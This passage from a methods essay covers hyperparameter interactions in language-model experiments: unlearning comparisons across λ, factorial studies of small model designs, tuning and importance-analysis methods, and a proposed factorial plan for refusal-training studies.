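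Qizhou Wang and Bo Han co-authored all three papers (*UnlearningSoup*, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and the calibration study), so the papers are not independent evidence. Claims that a method resists later retraining introduce more factors, because the result can also depend on the settings of the retraining.

### Methods crossed with λ

A large main effect can make a method sensitive to its settings, so sensitivity alone does not establish an interaction. Poor transfer of settings is closer to direct evidence, because the best setting then depends on the model or dataset. To find out whether a comparison between methods depends on tuning, researchers would need to run several methods over the same range of settings and report every result.

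Wang and colleagues' tuning tables do this for λ. They ran gradient difference and NPO at eight values of λ from 1 to 100, with the same learning rate for both. The table gives the Llama model's results after calibration at λ = 1 and λ = 100. Lower extraction strength is again better.

| Forget set | Gradient difference, λ = 1 | NPO, λ = 1 | Gradient difference, λ = 100 | NPO, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
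| 1% | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Gradient difference wins at λ = 1 and loses at λ = 100 on all three forget sets, a crossover interaction of 0.70 to 0.81. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the reversal or report repeated seeds, and some of their results are erratic. On the 5% set, gradient ascent with a KL term scored 0.41, 0.54 and 0.10 at λ values of 4, 7 and 10. But even if each result had a standard deviation of 0.2 due to chance, the average interaction over the three sets would be about three standard errors from zero.

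The reversal was much weaker on Phi-1.5. NPO was ahead at both ends of the range on the 1% and 10% sets. On the 5% set, gradient difference led by only 0.015 at λ = 1.

The interaction on Llama may also be due more to how λ is defined than to the methods themselves. In gradient difference, λ multiplies the ordinary loss on the retain set, while in Wang and colleagues' version of NPO it multiplies a KL divergence, so the same λ need not create the same pressure to retain. Gradient ascent with a KL term is a better match for NPO, since it has the same retain term and starts with the same push to forget. The ranking of those two methods did not reverse consistently. The KL version of gradient ascent did better at both ends of the λ range on the 1% set, and NPO did better at both ends on the 5% set. The ranking switched only on the 10% set, where the gap at λ = 100 was just 0.03.

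λ is thus best treated as a nuisance hyperparameter. When each uses its own best λ on Llama, gradient difference beats NPO on the 1% set (0.02 to 0.14) and the 10% set (0.10 to 0.32) and loses narrowly on the 5% set (0.09 to 0.04). For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues instead chose one λ per method for all three sets. For gradient difference they chose 2, which put it third on the 5% set with 0.34. A λ of 4 would have put it first.

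The learning rate could matter just as much, but Wang and colleagues varied it only for gradient ascent with a KL term. On the 10% set, the Llama model's extraction strength was 0.94 at 10⁻⁴, 0.28 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.52 at 10⁻⁶, a spread as large as the gap between the best and worst methods. They did not run the same sweep for NPO or the other methods, so it is unclear whether the ranking would change.

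Dorna and colleagues crossed the learning rate with λ for most of their methods, but they report only the best-performing version of each. They also released more than 450 trained models, including unlearned ones, so other researchers may be able to measure some of these interactions without training new models.

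## Factorial experiments on language models and what they cost

Measuring an interaction directly requires deliberately testing factors in combination. Two 2026 studies did this for the design of small language models. Neither measured safety, but together they illustrate what a planned experiment of 32 or 120 runs can reveal and what it leaves unresolved.

### Five design changes in sixteen combinations

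Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements on a baseline model with eight layers and about 51 million weights. Every run trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. The outcome was validation loss in nats, with lower values being better. This loss is the average of −log p over text the model had not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

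There are 32 ways to switch five changes on or off. Sengupta ran the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on: five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five. Sengupta used two seeds for each of the 16, for a total of 32 runs. The average effect of a change is the mean loss of the runs with it minus the mean loss of the runs without it.

| Change | What it does | Average effect on loss |
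|---|---|---|
| Experts | Replaces most feed-forward layers with many small networks, of which each token uses a few | −0.0983 |
| Muon | Uses a newer optimizer for the main weight matrices | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | Replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | Rescales the output of each sub-layer as well as its input | −0.0194 |
| Gate | Adds a learned filter to the output of attention, with narrower feed-forward layers to compensate | +0.0018 |

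Added alone to the original model, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as the extra normalisation did on average. But across the 16 combinations, it had no detectable effect on average. A paper that tested the gate only on the original model could have reported an improvement that other developers would not get.

Sengupta concludes that the large gains are mostly additive. Six of the ten pairwise interactions exceeded the noise margin of 0.0043. Each published figure is half the difference between one change's effect with and without the other, so a figure of 0.012 means that one change alters the benefit of the other by 0.024. The table converts the six figures into these separate effects, averaged over the remaining three changes.

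| Effect of | Depending on | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Hybrid | −0.063 | −0.038 |
| Gate | Muon | −0.010 | +0.013 |
| Extra normalisation | Experts | −0.008 | −0.031 |
| Muon | Experts | −0.041 | −0.060 |
| Gate | Experts | +0.009 | −0.005 |
| Gate | Extra normalisation | +0.007 | −0.003 |

Muon helps in every row, though the hybrid reduces its benefit by about 40%. The extra normalisation helps nearly four times as much with experts as without them. The gate appears to help without Muon and hurt with it, which its near-zero average effect hides. "Mostly add up" therefore describes the largest gains fairly well, but not the gate.

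Each of these changes combines several smaller ones. The experts roughly tripled the total number of weights, to 161 million, although each token used about as many as before. Sengupta tuned one learning rate for the standard optimizer and another for Muon, but did not retune either for each architecture. Part of the interaction between Muon and the hybrid could therefore reflect how well Muon's learning rate suited the hybrid.

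### What the sixteen combinations cannot separate

In this resolution V design, each pairwise estimate also includes the interaction of the other three changes. For example, the estimate for the gate and Muon is the sum of their own interaction and the three-way interaction of normalisation, experts and the hybrid. Each estimate of a single change's effect also includes the four-way interaction of the other changes. Sengupta notes that more seeds cannot separate these combined effects, and that the usual reading of the estimates as single and pairwise effects requires the higher-order interactions to be small.

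The published results allow a rough check of that assumption. If there were only single effects and pairwise interactions, the gate's effect at the baseline would equal its average effect minus its four pairwise figures. For the first seed, this gives

0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = 0.0007

The measured effect was −0.019, a gap of about 0.020. Chance should produce gaps of around 0.005, so interactions among three or more changes probably contribute. The gap combines 16 of these interactions, so they could produce it even if each were only about 0.005 in a random direction. The smallest of the six interactions in the table is also about 0.005, so some of the six may not be purely pairwise. The check depends on a single run of the baseline, which was not among the 16 selected combinations. Running the baseline with a second seed would strengthen the check and take little compute,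 and running the other 16 combinations would separate all the effects.

### Two estimates of the noise

One seed per combination leaves nothing over for measuring noise. Sengupta first used a method that Russell Lenth published in 1989, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats the typical size of an effect as noise. With the first seed, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The median size of the 15 effects is 0.0094, and 1.5 times that is 0.0141.
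2. Three effects (experts, Muon and the hybrid) are more than 2.5 times as large as 0.0141, so the method sets them aside as real.
3. The median of the other twelve is 0.0068, and 1.5 times that is 0.0102, the estimated standard error of an effect.

With 16 runs, the standard error of an effect is half the standard deviation of a single run, so this implies a standard deviation of about 0.020. The repeated runs gave 0.0036, about a sixth as much. Sengupta calculated the 0.0036 from the differences between the two seeds in 15 combinations and from five runs of the remaining one.

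Lenth's method overestimated the noise because many of the smaller effects were real. By its margin, only the three largest effects stood out, while the extra normalisation and every interaction would have looked like chance. A safety team that did not repeat its runs could make the same mistake and conclude that its settings do not interact. The lower noise estimate has limits too. Two seeds per combination give little information about any single combination, and runs with the same seed used the same data, which may have linked their errors.

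A single bug can also affect many runs in a factorial experiment. During development, a bug let the model use information from the next token, which made the loss very low but meaningless. Tests on narrower models had missed it. Sengupta fixed it before the final runs, but a bug in any one of the five changes would have affected half of those runs.

### An improvement that needs two changes at once

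In *ATMA*, Akbar (2026) tested all 120 combinations of five factors on models with about 370 million weights: three kinds of attention, five kinds of regularisation, and three choices with two levels each, including whether to add a recurrent memory. The models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and then had to retrieve a short code hidden in a text of 64,000 tokens.

RoPE is a standard way of encoding the positions of words, NoPE omits positions altogether, and Polar is Akbar's own design. Averaging over the other factors gives these accuracies:

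| Attention | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0% | 0% |
| NoPE | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Polar | 2.5% | 50.3% |

A one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) study that started from RoPE without memory would find that adding memory does nothing and that switching to Polar adds 2.5 points. It would miss the large gain that appears only when Polar and memory are combined. Keeping the best result at each step would miss it too, because NoPE would beat Polar in the first comparison and the search would end after memory raised accuracy to 8.6%.

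The RoPE row could hide a real benefit from memory, because its scores are at the floor of zero. Akbar also ran each combination only once. With Polar, memory and an extra training loss, restricting attention to a short window during training raised accuracy by 46 points under one regulariser and lowered it by 60 under another. That could be a huge interaction or chance variation across four runs. Chance is a serious possibility, because three later NoPE models had almost identical losses on short texts but losses of 4.1, 9.9 and 10.8 nats at 256,000 tokens.

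The evidence for an interaction between memory and attention is much stronger. Memory helped Polar in all 20 matched pairs of runs, by between 7.5 and 92.5 points. The pairs are not repeats of a single configuration, but an improvement in all 20 is very unlikely to be chance. A large factorial can support a firm conclusion about an average even when the results in individual cells are unreliable.

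### Tuning each option separately

If a team only wants to know which of two methods is better, it may not need to measure interactions. Google's tuning guide, which Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) also published as *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, recommends a separate search for each option. To compare DPO with PPO, for example, a team would:

1. List the nuisance hyperparameters for each method, such as the learning rate and β, and choose a range for each. The ranges can differ, because settings with the same name may do different jobs in different methods.
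2. Run a set of trials for each method, spreading them evenly over its ranges.
3. Check where the best trials lie. If they are close to the edge of a range, widen it and run more.
4. Compare the best trial of each method, after making sure that the winner was not just a lucky run.

The guide recommends evenly spread trials over an adaptive search at this stage. Evenly spread trials also help in studying interactions, because they include poor combinations as well as good ones.

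The comparison uses each method's best result, so it does not measure how sensitive either method is to a bad setting. The number of runs also multiplies. Twenty trials for each of two methods take 40 runs, and repeating the comparison at three model sizes takes 120. A team that cannot do that many runs has to fix some settings. According to the guide, fixing a setting does more damage the more strongly that setting interacts with the factor under study, and a team may not know the strength of the interaction in advance.

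### How the choice of search can change the answer

Separate tuning can still mislead, because the result can depend on which settings are searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this by comparing two optimizers, SGD and Adam, on an image-recognition task. They first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD did clearly better. When they also tuned ε, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update, the difference essentially disappeared.

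Both searches were reasonable, and the first result was not a statistical accident. A significance test accounts for the variation between runs within a search, but not for the choice of which settings to search.

The choice of ε mattered because Cooper and colleagues eventually used a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², so large that the gradient's size, the other part of the denominator of Adam's update, hardly affects the result. The wider search therefore let Adam behave almost like SGD with momentum, at a learning rate divided by ε. Whether that is a fair version of Adam depends on the question being asked, and which optimizer is better depends on whether that version is allowed.

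Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which researchers accept a conclusion only if no other search within a given budget could have led them to the opposite one. Their theoretical version divides a large random search into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. In practice, they required less than full agreement. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, drew 10,000 small samples from the results, and recorded which conclusion each sample favoured. About 79% of the samples contradicted the claim that SGD is better than Adam, so they would reject the claim at a 75% agreement threshold and draw no conclusion at 80%.

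This defence works only within the ranges that researchers search. If every search had kept ε at its default, all the groups could have agreed on the first answer. Safety papers should therefore publish and explain their ranges, particularly when the proposed method has more tunable settings than the methods it is compared with.

### Random search followed by functional ANOVA

A team that has already run many random combinations can estimate interactions from them with functional ANOVA. van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, describe the method:

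1. Collect the settings and result of each run.
2. Fit a model that predicts the result from the settings. They use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. For each value of one setting, average the predictions over all values of the others. This gives the setting's main effect.
4. Do the same for each pair of settings and subtract the two main effects. What remains is their interaction.
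5. Calculate what share of the variation in the predictions each part explains.

In the invented table of learning rates and KL penalties, the coefficients are 6.75 for the learning rate, 6.25 for the penalty and 5.75 for their interaction. Each term's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the shares are 39%, 33% and 28%. These shares do not show whether the interaction is a crossover, so the team would also need to look at the predicted results.

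The method is efficient only when each run takes little compute. van Rijn and Hutter required at least 150 runs per dataset for learning methods with up to six settings, and their roughly 250,000 runs averaged about 18 minutes of processor time each. For one type of classifier, the interaction between the two main settings mattered more than one of those settings did alone. The finding comes from methods older than language models, but it is a reason not to choose which settings to study by their separate effects.

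The share of variation each factor explains also depends on the range searched. In the largest models of *Mix, Don't Tune*, which were trained on a mixture of Arabic and English, the limit on repeating the Arabic text explained 89% of the variation close to the best settings but only 19% over the full grid. If a team includes learning rates that are far too high or too low, the learning rate will explain a large share of the variation.

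### Sharing credit among settings

An alternative is to measure how much each setting contributed to an improvement. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward. A setting's Shapley value is the average amount that changing it adds, taken over every order in which the settings could be changed.

Suppose a model scores 60 with default settings, 70 if a team tunes only the learning rate, 70 if it tunes only the momentum, and 71 if it tunes both. Whichever setting is tuned first adds 10 points and the other adds 1, so each adds 5.5 on average across the two orders. Their interaction is 71 − 70 − 70 + 60 = −9, which means they are largely substitutes. In an ordinary ablation that starts from the tuned model and resets one setting at a time, each reset would lower the score by only 1 point. This would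 suggest that neither setting matters, although tuning both gained 11 points.

Wever and colleagues found a case of substitution when they tuned a language model. They first compared one tuned configuration with the defaults, replacing every possible subset of its settings, and attributed most of the improvement to the learning rate. They then measured how much the model could gain from retuning each subset. On this measure, the learning rate and the momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction. The search that produced the tuned configuration had relied mainly on the learning rate, although tuning the momentum instead could have brought a similar gain. The first analysis could not show this alternative because it explained only that one configuration.

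Five settings have 32 subsets, and the second analysis needs a search for nearly every one. In practice, researchers run these searches on a model that predicts the results and needs little compute, so errors in its predictions carry over to the credit assigned to the settings. Wever and colleagues also tested a search that tunes each setting separately, which handled the individual effects well but missed gains that required joint tuning. Interactions among up to three settings were enough to describe most of the behaviour in their benchmarks.

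Safety studies are further complicated because they usually measure both harmfulness and usefulness. Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026), in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, build on evidence that which settings matter depends on the weight given to each goal. Their main tests used tasks chosen for having this property, so the results do not show how common it is. But a setting that barely affects refusals might strongly affect over-refusal, so a safety team should analyse the two separately before combining them.

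### A plan for five factors

Suppose a team wants to know how five factors affect the rate of harmful answers after refusal training. It could choose these levels:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Half the tuned rate | Twice the tuned rate |
| KL penalty, β | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Share of refusal data | 2% | 10% |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Model size | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |

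The team first finds a good learning rate for each model size, with the other settings near the middle of their ranges, and defines the learning-rate levels relative to it. Otherwise, an interaction between learning rate and model size might mean only that the two models need different learning rates. The number of training examples stays fixed, so the smaller batch gives four times as many updates, and the effect of batch size will include that difference.

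The table compares three designs. The standard errors assume two seeds per combination and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. Cost is measured in runs of the small model, assuming a run of the large model costs eight times as much.

| | OFAT | Half fraction | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before repeats | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| Single effects | 5, at the baseline only | 5, averaged over the other factors | 5, averaged over the other factors |
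| Pairwise interactions | None | 10, if higher-order ones are small | 10 |
| Higher-order interactions | None | None separately | 16 |
| Standard error of a single effect | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error of a pairwise interaction | – | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Cost with two seeds | 26 | 144 | 288 |

OFAT uses by far the least compute, partly because only one of its six configurations uses the large model. It would suit a team that wants to check for bugs or is committed to one baseline. It cannot show whether a weak KL penalty is safe at a high learning rate.

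The half fraction is the best starting point for most teams. With two seeds, it has about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points, or 5.2 points after correcting for ten tests. It would easily detect the 23-point interaction in the invented table. The full factorial requires twice as many training runs and is worth it mainly if the team has reason to expect interactions among three or more factors.

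For the half fraction, the team can select the 16 combinations with an odd number of factors at their high level, as Sengupta did, which include every configuration that changes a single factor. Adding the baseline, with all five factors at their low level, makes 17 configurations that contain the entire OFAT study. The team can then report the one-at-a-time effects beside the averages. It can also compare the measured baseline with the value predicted from the other 16 configurations, and a large gap would suggest higher-order interactions. With two seeds, the baseline adds 2 units.

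The team should run the configurations in random order, so that a change in software or hardware does not coincide with a change in one factor. It should also have people label some answers from every configuration. If one interaction stands out, the team should finally train new models with fresh seeds for the four combinations of its two factors, because the largest of ten estimates is probably too high.

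### When two levels are not enough

Testing a factor at two levels can reveal a slope but not a peak or a dip between them. Google's guide includes a plot in which the error is lowest at a learning rate of about 0.001 and much higher at 0.00001 and 0.1. Researchers who tested only those two extremes could find similar errors and conclude that the learning rate hardly matters.

A third level is worth adding when there is reason to expect a turning point inside the range. There nearly always is for a learning rate that varies by a factor of 100 or more, and there is for β in DPO under plain SGD, where the training equations predict a peak. A third level is also necessary if the team wants to recommend a particular value. Two levels are enough to choose between two methods, or to test a range so narrow that a curve within it would not affect any decision.

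A full factorial design with five factors has 243 combinations if every factor has three levels. It has 48 if only the learning rate has three levels and the other factors have two, and 72 if both the learning rate and β have three.

A check that needs fewer runs is to train a few models with every factor at its middle value. If the factors had only straight-line effects and interactions, the result there would match the average of all the corners. Suppose the corners average 12% harmful answers and three middle runs average 5%. At least one factor must then have a curved effect, although the team can't tell which from these runs. Rates of 4%, 5% and 20% at one factor's low, middle and high values would give the same gap, so the curve need not dip in the middle. The team would suspect the learning rate first, and could add a third level for it alone. A match would be weaker evidence that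 every effect is straight, because the curves of two factors can cancel out.

### Whether large models make this unaffordable

A team can afford to pretrain a tiny model 32 times, but not a large model that people use. Safety training is much cheaper than pretraining because it uses far less data.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 5×10¹⁷ operations, and 32 such runs take 1.5×10¹⁹. That is about five times as much computation as Sengupta's 32 runs, and a single modern data-centre processor performing 4×10¹⁴ operations per second would need about ten hours. RLHF takes considerably more computation because the model has to generate answers throughout training, and testing adds more. Even so, published studies already have compute budgets of this kind. Spangher and colleagues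 trained more than 3,500 models with 2 billion weights, and Joshi and colleagues ran 21 combinations with three seeds on each of three tasks, using models with 7 billion weights.

The objection is stronger for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers usually respond by screening the factors on small models and confirming a few combinations at full size. In the plan above, a team could run all 16 combinations of the other four factors on the small model, then train the large model with the four combinations of the two factors that interacted most. With two seeds per combination, this takes eight large runs instead of the 32 needed to test all 16 combinations at full size.

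However, model size may itself interact with the other factors, as the reversals in preference training suggested. The best measurements come from *Mix, Don't Tune*, which varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) and the limit on repeated Arabic text. The table breaks down the variation in loss at three model sizes.

| Model size | Single effects | Pairwise interactions | Three-way interaction and noise |
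|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 84.1% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 600 million | 68.9% | 29.3% | 1.8% |
| 1.43 billion | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.6% |

At 380 million weights, the interaction between learning rate and weight decay accounted for only 2.9% of the variation, so a team screening at that size would reasonably have ignored it. At 1.43 billion weights, it accounted for about 24%, and tuning the two settings one after the other could miss the best pair by several percent. Most of the three-way interaction's share came from five combinations with very poor results, and it drops to about 4% without them. The pairwise interactions remain when those five are excluded, and two of them then account for about 70% of the variation. Each combination was run only once.

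Interactions can be large in small models too. In a separate grid of 150-million-parameter models trained only on Arabic, the interaction between learning rate and amount of data accounted for 37.5% of the variation. Most of that came from one very low learning rate, which left the models undertrained when there was plenty of data.

The same study also contains the best argument for screening. The researchers chose a learning rate and weight decay on the smallest model and rescaled them for wider models with μP. When they trained larger models on the mixture with those settings, the loss on held-out Arabic text was always within 0.6% of the best that a full search found. The small model was therefore a good guide to settings that work, which is all many developers need. But it was a poor guide to how the settings interact, so results from a small model can't support a paper's claim that a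 safeguard works on a large model regardless of the learning rate.

A team that confirms only the combinations that looked important in the small model would also miss an interaction that appears only in the large one. It can reduce this risk by screening at two small sizes and checking whether any interaction grows between them. It can also use one or two of its large runs to test combinations that are far from the baseline and were not singled out by the screening, then compare the results with the small-model predictions. If those predictions fail, the team should limit its conclusions to the sizes it tested.
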